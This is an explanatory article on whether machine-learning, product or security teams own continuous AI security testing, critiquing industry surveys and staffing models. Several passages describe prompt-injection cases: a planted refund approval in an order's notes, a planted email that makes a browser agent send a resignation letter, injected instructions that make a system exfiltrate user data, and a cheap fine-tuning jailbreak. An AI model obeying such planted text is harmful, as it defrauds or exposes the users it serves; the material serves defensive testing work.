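# Who owns continuous security testing of AI systems: machine-learning, product and security teams

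## What continuous AI security testing is and why several teams share it

Continuous AI security testing means deliberately attacking an AI system, before launch and for as long as it runs, to find out how someone could make it fail or misbehave. Practitioners call this adversarial testing, and they call a group that does it as a job an AI red team. The testing is continuous when the organization repeats it on a schedule and after every material change. This requires a test suite, a stored set of attack cases with the expected behavior for each, which testers rerun. The suite can also be part of a release gate, a check that a change must pass before it reaches users unless a named person exempts it.

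Three teams in a company take part in this work. The machine-learning (ML) team is made up of the data scientists and engineers who train, adapt, select or operate the model. The product team is made up of the managers and engineers who build and run the application around the model and are responsible for its results. The security team protects the organization's systems, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO). People disagree about which team should lead. The reasons for sharing the work come from how AI systems change and how they fail.

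In a hypothetical example, an online retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model that it buys from a supplier as a hosted service. The retailer's engineers wrote the assistant's standing instructions (the prompt), connected it to the order records and gave it a tool that issues refunds. When a customer complains about a broken lamp, the assistant looks up the order and issues a refund without any employee handling the case.

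### What the testers attack

The model is one of several targets in AI security testing. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define the system to include prompts, retrieved documents, stored memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. They also treat the authority a company delegates to the system as a separate component. Two companies can run the same model and carry very different risks because they delegate different authority to their systems.

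Prompt injection is probably the most important attack for the retailer. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. For example, a fraudster could write in an order's delivery-notes field that a supervisor has already approved a full refund. The note has no effect until the assistant opens the record. The supplier's own safety tests will not cover this, because the supplier has never seen the field. Testing the model alone also would not show whether the refund tool accepts another customer's order number or an amount above the price paid. Those limits depend on permissions, which can only be tested in the assembled application.

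Natanzi and Tang recommend that the suite include known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), injection patterns, poisoned documents for the retrieval system, privacy probes, tool misuse and availability stress tests. They also urge care with attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the attacker the desired result, because it counts unsafe text from a chatbot the same as an unauthorized email from an agent.

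### Why a pass expires

A passed test is evidence about one configuration, and the most obvious change to that configuration is a new model version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that average accuracy can rise while individual items get worse. It also found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that predicted across tasks which items would get worse. The paper measured accuracy, not resistance to attack, but there is no obvious reason why refusals should hold up better. If nobody can predict which cases an update will break, the team has to rerun them.

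Adapting a model can also make it less safe. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models sold as a service, describes an experiment in which researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also degraded safety, which is a bigger concern for a company acting in good faith. If the retailer's ML team fine-tuned the assistant on last year's support chats, it would have reason to rerun every refusal test.

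Other changes can affect security without altering the model. An assistant given a warmer tone at a product manager's request may be easier to talk into a refund. A new order field gives an attacker another place to insert text. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 doesn't change the attack success rate, but it multiplies the possible loss per attack by ten, so a rate the company used to accept may no longer be acceptable.

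Test results can also go out of date when the AI system hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser agent that reads web pages and email and acts for its user. OpenAI trained a second language model to attack the agent, rewarding successful attacks and letting the attacker rehearse each one against a simulation of the agent. The automated attacker found strategies that neither the company's human red-teaming nor outside reports had turned up. In one, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

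*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a frozen set of high-value cases whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates or retrieval ranking changes, and after major updates to the document collection. The owner of a refund assistant would want to add changes to tools and permissions, which that list omits. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, pairs the lasting set with a fresh one drawn from different conditions. It also offers a simple measure of how far an update changed the system's behavior. This measure, called behavioral drift, is the probability that a request gets a different type of outcome under the new version than under the old one. Types of outcome might include answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person and approving an action. A team estimates the probability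 from its stored cases. If 6 of the retailer's 200 stored cases end in a different type of outcome after an update, the estimated drift is 0.03 and somebody should look at those six, though some may be improvements. The measure misses changes within an outcome type, so it would show no drift if an assistant that used to answer politely began answering with another customer's address.

### How this differs from testing ordinary software

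Ordinary software mostly does the same thing with the same input, so a single pass or fail is informative. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several of Anthropic's Claude models, and some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. How much this matters depends on the test. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated a subset of its attacks three times on three models. The standard deviation of the success rate averaged 7.1 percentage points and ranged from zero to 11.5. All of that variation came from the attacker, a language model that improvised its dialogue, so a good score may only mean that the attacker happened to produce weak dialogue in that run. The results in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) are more reassuring, since the number of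 successful attacks varied by at most one over three runs in 27 of 30 categories.

One remedy is to score repeated trials together. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI agents, uses an existing measure that estimates the chance that all of $k$ trials succeed. With $c$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If the assistant resists a refund attack in nine trials out of ten, the estimated chance that it resists three attempts in a row is 70%, and for five in a row it is 50%. A fraudster with a free account can easily try five times. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2025, also warns that many defenses in machine learning are only probabilistic.

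Flaws in AI systems can also be harder to repair than those in conventional software. In an SQL injection attack, text that an attacker types into a web form reaches the database as a command. Developers can close that hole for good by writing the query so that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models offer no such fix. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in line between the two. Prompt injection may therefore never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be, and OpenAI also considers it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The risk that remains after fixes and safeguards is called the residual risk, and the risk owner is the named person with authority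 to accept it for the organization. David C wants risk owners as well as security teams to know that this risk will remain.

Teams can therefore choose among several partial fixes for a finding. Natanzi and Tang list changes to prompts, safety policies, retrieval filters, stored memories, model versions, tool permissions and data sources. OpenAI responded to its Atlas finding by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it, but its account does not include attack rates from before and after. The retailer cannot retrain a model it does not own, but it can write ordinary code that caps refunds and rejects any order outside the logged-in customer's account. David C recommends this kind of fixed limit ahead of attempts to filter out malicious text.

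The retailer also cannot keep the system it tests from changing. Chishti and colleagues describe how suppliers alter model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without announcing a new version. They cite bugs that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, with no change to the interface that customers use. In their own trial, a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a hint of a silent update. They may be right, but this was a small manual trial through a web interface, and the same prompt can fail by chance. They concede that a customer often cannot tell an update from ordinary randomness. The retailer has to do its own checking, whatever the supplier owes its customers by contract or law.

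### What each team knows and controls

The ML team knows why the company chose this model, what data was used to adapt it and which settings it runs with. The team can switch versions, fine-tune the model or recommend another supplier. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025), data scientists create, train and test models, and machine-learning engineers turn them into services that other software can call. It also notes that data scientists often lack experience in building production software. When the model is bought, the supplier holds much of the deeper knowledge, and the retailer's ML team may be two people who select and configure the model.

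The product team controls the release and the revenue that depends on it. It also knows what the assistant is supposed to do. Attack expertise is not enough to decide, for example, whether a $20 goodwill refund to a persistent customer is a successful attack or good service. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on existing models. They have to judge behavior that depends on context and is often hard to define, under the ordinary constraints of product development. Their job groups were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketers, and did not include security staff.

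The security team brings knowledge of attackers and sets security policy. The Cloud Security Alliance assigns it threat modeling (working out who might attack a system and how), guardrails, monitoring and incident response. But David C has noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications think prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, so they may expect a fix that does not exist. According to OpenSSF, data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less about security on average than conventional developers do. Evans and Shorov (2025) conclude that neither software developers nor data specialists can fully manage the risks to a machine-learning pipeline alone.

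When the knowledge is spread across several teams, it is easy to lose track of who answers for the result. The responsible person does the work, while the accountable person answers for the outcome. At the retailer, a security engineer might be responsible for running the refund attacks every week, while the head of customer service is accountable for what the assistant pays out. If the assistant pays a thousand fraudulent claims, the head of customer service has to explain it, whether or not the engineer ran the attacks.

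### DevSecOps and MLSecOps

Companies first had a version of this argument about ordinary software. DevOps combined software development with the work of keeping systems running, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, trace it to Patrick Debois in 2008. Releases sped up, but security tended to remain a checkpoint at the end. DevSecOps builds security checks into everyday development and operation instead of leaving them to a final review. SC Media's *DevSecOps Needs Less Hype, More Adoption in 2018* credits the concept to Neil MacDonald and Cameron Haight, analysts at the research firm Gartner, in 2012. Practitioners still hadn't agreed on the order of the parts of the name by 2016, judging by Tischart's *DevOpsSec, SecDevOps, DevSecOps* from that year. According to the literature review *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), some early academic work tried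 to determine whether the term was just a buzzword.

MLSecOps applies the same idea to data, models and machine-learning pipelines. It adds security to MLOps, the practice of building, deploying and monitoring models through repeatable processes. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) dates MLOps to 2015. Robust Intelligence (2023), a vendor of AI security products, credits Eugene Neelou with coining "MLSecOps" in 2017, but the evidence is weak because the claim comes from a company blog post by someone who had organized a competition with Neelou. The term spread slowly. *Jack of More Trades* (2024), an account of a conference talk published by ISC2, a professional body for security staff, still introduced it as one of the latest abbreviations. There are now newer terms for language models (LLMOps) and agents (AgentOps), though the Cloud Security Alliance would prefer to treat both as part of MLOps.

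The DevSecOps slogan, in OpenSSF's wording, is that security "becomes everyone's responsibility". This describes who does the work, but not who is accountable.

### Two proposals for dividing the work

The OpenSSF white paper, which grew out of work at Ericsson and Dell, describes the people involved through personas, invented characters with names and jobs. Allison the AI/ML engineer takes models into production. Timmy the test engineer finds that outputs have become probabilistic and good test cases are no longer obvious. Pang the product security engineer sits with the developers and runs security assessments. A table assigns these and other personas to nine stages, from planning to monitoring. Pang appears at every stage, while Timmy appears at only two, both before deployment. Once the model is serving users, only Pang and Allison remain. The table includes no product manager, and the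 paper omits executives on purpose. OpenSSF offers the table to show who is accountable at each stage, but the table lists two to four personas per stage without marking which of them answers for the outcome. The paper does promise "shared responsibility" among developers, security practitioners and operations teams.

Zhang and colleagues go further and create a job for the purpose. Their SecMLOps framework, published in January 2026, has eight roles:

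| Role | Part in security |
|---|---|
| Business stakeholder (for example, a product owner) | Sets security strategy and oversees policy |
| Solution architect | Designs security in from the start |
| Data scientist | Builds models that withstand attack |
| Data engineer | Protects the data and its pipelines |
| Software engineer | Follows secure design and coding practices |
| DevOps engineer | Builds security into release automation and monitoring |
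| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the technical roles and runs the machine-learning infrastructure |
| SecMLOps engineer | Assesses and tests security, monitors it and leads incident response |

The first row at least includes the product side. The last row assigns security testing to a dedicated engineer, who needs expertise in testing, monitoring and incident handling within machine-learning environments. A small retailer probably wouldn't have such an engineer.

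Both schemes are proposals rather than descriptions of common practice. Pang and Timmy are illustrations, and neither document reports how many companies employ people like them. Zhang and colleagues call their framework a paradigm rather than a prescriptive implementation and demonstrate it on one pedestrian-detection system. Both schemes also apply mainly to companies that train their own models, and OpenSSF deliberately concentrates on classic machine learning. At the retailer, the supplier would handle much of the data scientist's and data engineer's work, but neither the personas nor the eight roles include a supplier.

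## How many organizations test AI systems after launch

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of organizations that check or test their AI systems ranges from about 7% to 96%, mostly because the respondents and the definition of a test differed. Four of the sponsors sell security or software testing, so they benefit from results that show a lot of danger and too little testing. The surveys come close to measuring how many organizations keep attacking their own AI systems after launch, but none measures it exactly.

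### Checks before deployment

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) shows the most encouraging trend. In its survey, 64% of respondents said their organization has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% whose organizations review periodically and 24% whose organizations review once. Another 29% said their organization has no such process, and 7% didn't know.

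The question covers only checks made before deployment, so it can't show how many organizations test a live system by attacking it. Respondents could also answer yes without attacking anything. The online retailer with the refund assistant could say yes because someone read the model supplier's security documents before signing the contract. It's unclear what "periodically" means for a review before deployment. Some respondents may have meant that they check a tool again once staff are using it, and others that they review each new tool as it arrives. The World Economic Forum treats the 40% as a sign of progress towards "continuous assurance", which is a generous reading. Its figure of roughly a third of organizations with no process includes respondents who didn't know whether they had one.

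The World Economic Forum ran the survey between late August and the start of October 2025 and kept responses from 804 people in 92 countries. Of these, 316 were CISOs, 105 were chief executives and 123 were other senior executives. The other 260 came from groups such as academia, civil society and the public sector, so about a third of the answers may have little to do with companies. The Forum doesn't sell security testing. The 27-point jump in one year is probably too big to be noise, though some of it could come from a change in who answered.

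### Regular testing

Cobalt sells penetration tests, which are authorized attacks on a client's systems. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that 66% of organizations carry out regular security assessments, including penetration tests, of their products built on generative AI. The figure comes from a survey of 450 security practitioners, managers and executives in early 2025. "Regular" implies that the assessments are repeated, but they could happen only once a year, and an assessment doesn't have to include an attack.

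According to one heading in Cobalt's report, only a third of respondents test regularly, but according to the paragraph under it, a third do not. The 66% figure appears again later in the report, so the heading is almost certainly wrong.

The breakdown by industry is even less reliable. In education, Cobalt reports that 33% of respondents assess their AI products regularly, 67% worry about leaks of training data and 100% worry about bias. These are all multiples of a third, which suggests that the education sample may have been as small as three people. *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (THE Journal, 2026) may also rest on very few respondents. It reports that 6% of education organizations have done AI red teaming, based on a survey of 225 leaders in ten industries by the software company Kiteworks. If each industry had about the same number of respondents, education had 22 or 23, and 6%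 would be one or two organizations. The article's headline also gives the figure as 6% of "student-facing systems" instead of 6% of organizations.

Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) shows how much a question's wording can change the answer, even within one survey. Pentera, which sells security-testing software, commissioned the December 2025 survey of 300 senior security and IT executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. When asked where they direct their penetration testers, 52% included their AI systems. When asked which AI-related threat scenarios their red teaming or offensive security program tests, only 4% said they hadn't added any, which implies that 96% of these companies test for AI threats.

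The list of scenarios explains part of the difference. The most common choice, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated material. A company that sends its employees a fake email written by a chatbot is testing its employees, not an AI system. But 68% also said they test prompt injection or other manipulation of language models, so at least 16% of the respondents reported testing prompt injection while leaving AI out of their penetration tests. A separate red team may do that work, or people answering an eight-minute online survey may have chosen options that sounded right. In the same survey, 30% chose unclear testing methods as one of their two biggest barriers, and 1% described themselves as very confident, "well-prepared and tested".

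### What developers and testers report

Another widely reported number is that 33% of organizations red-team their AI, cited in ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws*. It comes from a survey by Applause, which sells software testing done by a large crowd of freelancers. Applause announced that more than 4,400 people took part, but that total includes consumers as well as developers and quality-assurance professionals, so the 33% may be based on far fewer developers and testers.

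In Applause's *State of Digital Quality in AI* (2025), 619 people answered the question about techniques for testing AI products, and 32.5% of them, about 201 people, chose adversarial testing or red teaming. They answered as individuals, and several may work for the same company, so the figure is not a count of organizations. The consumers surveyed answered other questions, about things like hallucinations and how often a chatbot understood them.

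Applause surveyed its own community of testers, along with customers, prospects and social media followers, in February and early March 2025. People who test software for a living or follow a testing company online probably work at places that test more than average. But many respondents were building things like image recognition and recommendation engines, which a team might not think to red team. Applause wondered whether the figure was low because some organizations were building only internal tools. The question also didn't ask when the testing happened, so an attack on a prototype counted the same as a weekly attack on the live product.

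Applause repeated the survey a year later with different categories. *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) reports that 39% of teams used human-led red teaming and 23% used automated red teaming. A team can do both, so between 39% and 62% used at least one. The question about techniques received 1,215 answers, more than the year before. Red teaming may well have become more common over the year, but the change in wording makes it hard to tell by how much.

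SANS (2026), a security training organization, reports that red teaming "moved from minority to majority practice in a single year", from 33% to 61%. These are the shares of security practitioners who use AI to help them attack other systems, so they don't measure how many organizations test AI systems after launch. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a phishing email for a client exercise is in the 61%, even if that client has no AI.

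### HackerOne's coverage gap

HackerOne runs bug bounties (programs that pay outside researchers for reporting flaws) and sells AI red teaming. In January and February 2026, it surveyed 303 security leaders in six countries, all at organizations with at least $250 million in revenue. It accepted only people who oversee or contribute to tracking, managing or testing AI systems. Such people can give informed answers, but this requirement excludes organizations where nobody has that job, which are the least likely to test.

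HackerOne (2026) reports that 94% of respondents operate more AI and machine-learning systems than a year ago, and that 66% formally test at least 61% of theirs. It calls the 28-point difference between these two figures the "AI Security Gap".

The 28-point gap mixes two different quantities, because it subtracts the share of organizations whose testing passes a threshold (66%) from the share whose number of AI systems grew at all (94%). A company that went from four AI systems to five, and tests all five, is in both groups. If no organization had added a system that year and all of them tested exactly as they do now, the gap would be minus 66 points.

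The 28 has one valid meaning, which HackerOne doesn't give. If 94% of organizations grew and only 66% pass the threshold, at least 28% grew and didn't pass it. The simpler figure is the 34% that don't pass the threshold, whether or not they grew. HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, the web page for the full report, gives this figure as "more than a third" of security leaders and defines the gap as testing 60% or less of an organization's AI systems.

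Even the 34% depends on respondents knowing how many AI systems they have. Only 55% told HackerOne that they fully track unsanctioned AI use, and none of the 300 executives Pentera surveyed claimed full visibility. An organization that tests eight of the ten systems on its list would report 80% coverage, but if employees have connected ten more that nobody listed, the real coverage is 40%. A system tested once before launch also counts the same as one tested every week. Companies may need continuous testing, as HackerOne's chief executive concludes from the research, but the share of systems tested isn't evidence of how often companies test them.

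Among organizations in the gap, 89% of security leaders reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. HackerOne's headline described these organizations as ones that "lack testing", although they may test up to 60% of their systems. Williams (2026), in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*, an article for the trade site SecurityBrief UK, reported that 89% of organizations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems, a finding that does not appear in HackerOne's press release. The article gives the 89% figure correctly further down, but a reader who stopped after the second paragraph would think that only about one organization in ten tests comprehensively, when two-thirds had told HackerOne that they test most of their systems.

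### Whether wider coverage prevents incidents

HackerOne also claims that wider testing makes incidents less likely. As proof, its press release says that organizations testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an incident than those with lower coverage. The report's web page gives the same 16% for organizations testing "most systems". The 91% threshold is probably the right one, because the 61% threshold doesn't match HackerOne's overall incident rate of 84%. With that threshold, a third of respondents would have a rate of 89% and two-thirds a rate 16% lower, about 75%, which gives about 80% overall.

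The difference at the 61% threshold is small and could be due to chance. For the overall rate to be 84%, organizations above the threshold must have had a rate of about 81%, compared with 89% below it. The groups contain roughly 200 and 103 people, so the margin of error on that eight-point difference is also about eight points.

A bigger problem is that organizations with eight to ten AI systems reported 82% more types of attack than those with two, according to HackerOne. Full coverage is also easier to reach with two systems than with ten, since a company that tests nine of its ten systems has 90% coverage and just misses the top group. The number of systems could therefore explain the whole pattern even if testing had no effect.

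Suppose, for example, that every AI system has a 30% chance of an incident each year, whether or not anyone tests it. A company with two systems then has a $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ chance of at least one incident, and a company with ten has a $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$ chance. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of company, and 60% of the small ones and 20% of the large ones test everything, about 63% of the companies that test everything will have an incident, compared with about 82% of the others. Full testing appears to cut the risk by almost a quarter, even though the example assumes it has no effect.

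*Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, an article for HackerOne by Stephens, the founder of a security consultancy, notes that attacks and costs show the same pattern even as organizations add testing methods. This hints that size matters, because large organizations may have more attacks, higher costs and more testing methods. HackerOne could check this by comparing organizations that have the same number of systems. Companies may also buy more testing after an attack.

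An opposite bias would make testing look less useful than it is. The question counted vulnerabilities as well as attacks, and testing finds vulnerabilities. If the retailer's security engineer discovers that the refund tool accepts another customer's order number, the retailer has an incident to report, while a competitor that has the same flaw but doesn't test has none.

HackerOne's survey defined an incident broadly. The answers Stephens lists include insecure interfaces between programs, prompt injection, and model failures such as hallucinations, which 46% of respondents reported. A large company would be unlikely to run several language models for a year without a hallucination. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports a rate about a quarter of HackerOne's 84%. The two companies surveyed different people, but a narrower definition of an incident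 probably accounts for much of the difference.

The survey can't show how many incidents wider coverage would prevent. OpenAI's work on its browser agent is a better argument for testing, because there the testing found a particular attack and the company could respond.

### Businesses of every size

The surveys discussed so far all reached people who were easy to recruit or who already worked on the problem. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, used a random sample of 2,112 businesses. The research company Ipsos interviewed them by telephone and online between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses. The departments use the results to make policy and do not sell testing.

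AI was a new topic that year. The survey found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Only this 31% got the next question, about whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. Of these, 24% said yes, 38% planned to within 12 months and 31% had no plans. The share of all businesses with any such practice is therefore

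$$0.31 \times 0.24 \approx 0.074,$$

or about 7%. Charities come out at about 7% too, from 25% and 27%.

The 24% figure covers more than testing, since a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot would count as a practice. Only 13% of businesses had done penetration testing of any kind, on any system, in the past year. The 24% also includes some businesses that had no AI to protect yet. But even if every business with a practice had already adopted AI, those businesses would make up only about 35% of adopters ($0.074/0.21$).

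The 7% differs from the Forum's 64% mostly because the surveys reached different kinds of organizations. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, and in many of them the owner or chief executive is in charge of cyber security. Nearly half of all the businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them. Among large businesses (250 or more employees), 45% had adopted AI tools, but the survey reached only 155 large businesses. A program of repeated test attacks would be a waste of money for a corner shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The vendors' respondents are unusual compared with UK businesses as a whole, and the 7% doesn't mean that the other 93% are negligent.

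### What the surveys support together

Three of the results are almost identical, at 64% from the Forum, 66% from Cobalt and 66% from HackerOne. The match is a coincidence, because one is about checks before deployment, one about regular assessments and one about the proportion of systems tested. The retailer could count as a yes in every survey without ever having attacked the live assistant.

| Survey | Result | What would be enough for the retailer to count |
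|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 64% have a process to assess AI tools | Reading the supplier's security documents before signing |
| Cobalt | 66% regularly assess generative AI products | A yearly review of the assistant's settings |
| Pentera | 96% test an AI-related scenario | Sending staff a fake email written by AI |
| HackerOne | 66% formally test at least 61% of their systems | One formal test of the assistant before launch |
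| Applause | 33% use adversarial testing or red teaming | An attack on the prototype |
| DSIT and the Home Office | 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI have a security practice for it | A rule about what staff may type into a chatbot |

The figures are more useful as upper limits on how common continuous testing is. A company that tests continuously could also answer yes to the questions Cobalt, Applause and the UK government asked about weaker practices, so continuous testing should be no more common than those practices. The limit is two-thirds among the security professionals Cobalt surveyed, a third among the developers and testers Applause surveyed in 2025, and about 7% across all UK businesses in late 2025. The true shares are probably well below these limits, because rerunning a test suite after every change to a prompt is much more demanding than an annual assessment.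 The limits may also have risen since, as both the Cobalt survey and the first Applause survey date from early 2025.

Better data may be coming. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, two security practitioners, are running a ten-question survey because they think existing ones rarely show which AI assets organizations protect or who makes those decisions. To settle how many organizations test after launch, a survey would need a question something like this:

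> These questions are about the AI system whose name comes first alphabetically among those your organization has used for at least a year. In the past 12 months, how many times did its model, prompt, tools, permissions or data sources change in a way that could affect security? After how many of those changes did someone test the system by attacking it? How many other times did someone run such a test on a schedule?

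Asking about one system lets companies answer even if they don't know how many they have, and choosing it alphabetically stops respondents from picking the one they're proudest of. Counting the system's changes helps show whether it is tested often enough, since four test attacks a year would be plenty if it changed twice but very few if it changed every week. Customers still couldn't count changes that their supplier didn't announce.

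The sample should be random, as in the UK survey, and limited to organizations that already run AI. At the UK's adoption rate, 2,112 businesses would include roughly 440 that use AI. That is enough to estimate a share to within about five percentage points, though fewer than 440 would have had a system in use for a year. The interviewer would also have to find the person who keeps the test records, because a CISO may not know which tests the product team reruns before each release, and the product team may not know about the security team's penetration tests.

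## Where the testing team sits in the organization

The people who test a company's AI systems by attacking them can belong to the security team, the ML team, the product team or a dedicated AI red team that combines the skills of all three. Their manager sets their priorities, so it matters whether that manager also has a launch date to meet. Few companies publish where their testers sit. Those that do are mostly technology companies with far more specialists than the online retailer with the refund assistant, and at least one uses several arrangements at once.

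### Testing led by the security team

When the security team leads, the testers usually report to a head of offensive security (the staff who attack the company's own systems), who reports to the CISO. The product team requests a test much as it would for any other software, and describes the system's model, the contents of its prompt, the data it reads and what its tools can do. The testers agree on a scope, attack the system and send back their findings.

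Team names can be a poor guide to which security team tests an AI system. GitLab, whose platform for software developers includes AI agents, publishes much of its internal handbook. On the handbook page *Red Team*, the team answers no to a question about penetration testing and refers people who want bugs found in the product to Security Research. GitLab's job advertisement *Senior AI Product Security Researcher* assigns hands-on penetration testing of the company's agents to someone in the Security Platforms & Architecture team. Application security engineers also run their own reviews, which according to GitLab's *Application Security* can include threat modeling, code review and tests on the running program, with each stage informing the next.

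GitLab also has an AI Security group, created in its reorganization for fiscal year 2027. Its mission is to secure "the AI working environment from endpoint to model" (GitLab, *AI Security*, 2026). That could include attacking GitLab's own agents, but the page lists no testing duties, and in August 2026 the group had a technical lead but no engineering manager yet. GitLab's *AI Security Working Group*, a committee that dates from June 2025, brings together engineering and security staff around the agent platform. A product manager with a new agent to test could reasonably have approached four or five different groups, though the reorganization may since have merged some of them.

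In *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming*, Givre bases his argument more on attitude than on technical knowledge. He argues that security staff already have the habit that is hardest to teach, asking how a system fails when someone is trying to break it. AI engineers, who succeed when the system answers well, tend to test whether it will produce harmful content, he says, while a security tester asks whether a planted document can make the agent send an email. Companies don't rely on developers to check their own code for injection flaws either. Givre concedes that security staff would need to learn four things: how an application assembles the text a model reads, how retrieval systems feed documents into it, what permissions an agent's tools carry, and how to score results that vary from one run to the next. None of these requires a background in machine learning. Givre's company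 sells training in AI red-teaming to security staff, so his business benefits if they lack these skills but can learn them in a course.

The usual reply is that security teams lack access to the model and don't know enough about it. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* says they are left with systems they "didn't design, didn't know about, and can't easily test".

A testing team often doesn't need access to the inside of a model. Some attacks do require it. In these, the attacker computes gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input, and uses them to search for text that breaks the model's safeguards. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of Microsoft's AI red team, reports that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. In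 one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions. They then injected an instruction that made the system write a script to run those functions and send out private user data. They wrote the injected prompts by hand. Most commercial systems also don't provide the access that gradient attacks need. At the retailer, neither the ML team nor the security team can see inside the supplier's model.

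The concern that security teams lack AI knowledge is harder to dismiss. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, also rank a strong attacker mindset above technical background, and note that prompt injection doesn't take a doctorate. But Google's and Microsoft's testers have plenty of AI specialists to ask, so their success is weak evidence that a security team with none would do as well. Such a team could be misled, for example, by Givre's assurance that anyone who has modeled SQL injection will recognize the pattern when a retrieved document carries hidden instructions. The comparison does help engineers find the flaw, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre warned about it because SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection has none.

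Where the testing team should sit depends largely on whether the company trains its own models. NVIDIA regards existing offensive security teams as likely equipped for reconnaissance and ordinary technical flaws, but names machine-learning researchers for weaknesses in the model itself, such as poisoned training data or the extraction of memorized data. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own records has to deal with weaknesses of this kind, while a retailer that doesn't train its own models mostly does not.

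The refund assistant suits a security-led test quite well. A tester who has never trained a model will still try another customer's order number within the first hour, because testers try that on any web shop. They are more likely to miss an injection that works only some of the time, by planting a fake supervisor's approval in the delivery notes and moving on after it fails once. An injection that works 40% of the time will fail a single try 60% of the time, but five tries will all fail only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$), so the tester needs to know to repeat the attempt.

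### Testing led by the ML team

If the ML team does the testing, a request doesn't have to go far within the organization. The data scientists who check a new model version for accuracy add attacks to the same run and report the results to their manager, the head of data or AI. They can start testing before there is a product.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the developers of the image generator MAI-Image-1 tested it in five steps. They attacked the raw model with every external safety filter off, then switched the filters on. Next they ran Microsoft's own adversarial prompts and added detectors for what got through, and then they used an outside benchmark. Finally, they tested child safety, where they made the filters stricter and accepted that some harmless pictures would be blocked too. The raw-model test would be hard for outsiders to arrange,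 and it is valuable because it shows how much harm the filters prevent. After the launch, the team built its own testing platform and used it on the next version.

Some images still got through in the later steps, and Microsoft describes these as mild or ambiguous. It uses similar words for the few potentially harmful images found in a manual review of more than 2,000 from the next version, MAI-Image-2, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. These descriptions may well be fair, and separate assessment teams reviewed the results before release, but outsiders can't check them without failure rates or an independent reviewer's labels. People who built a model also have an obvious reason to call its remaining failures ambiguous.

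Builders who test their own model can also know too much about it to attack it well, which is the opposite of the complaint that security teams know too little. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do AI red teaming or work close to it, including three engineers who double as red teamers. One interviewee, a university researcher, said that testers who know how a model was trained look for the bugs its training suggests, fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. This is one person's opinion, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the study is better evidence of how testing can go wrong than of how often it does.

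The retailer's ML team is two people who chose the model and configured it. They would be the first to know about a switch to a new version and would probably think to repeat a test. But they would be testing their own recommendation, and if the assistant turns out to be easy to fool, somebody will ask why they picked that supplier. They also don't own the refund tool, so they could spend a week trying to get the assistant to insult a customer or reveal its prompt without finding out that the tool accepts amounts above the price paid.

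### Testing led by the product team

In the third arrangement, product engineers run the attacks on their own application and still report to the head of the product. One or two of them, often called security champions, get extra training and act as the link to the security team.

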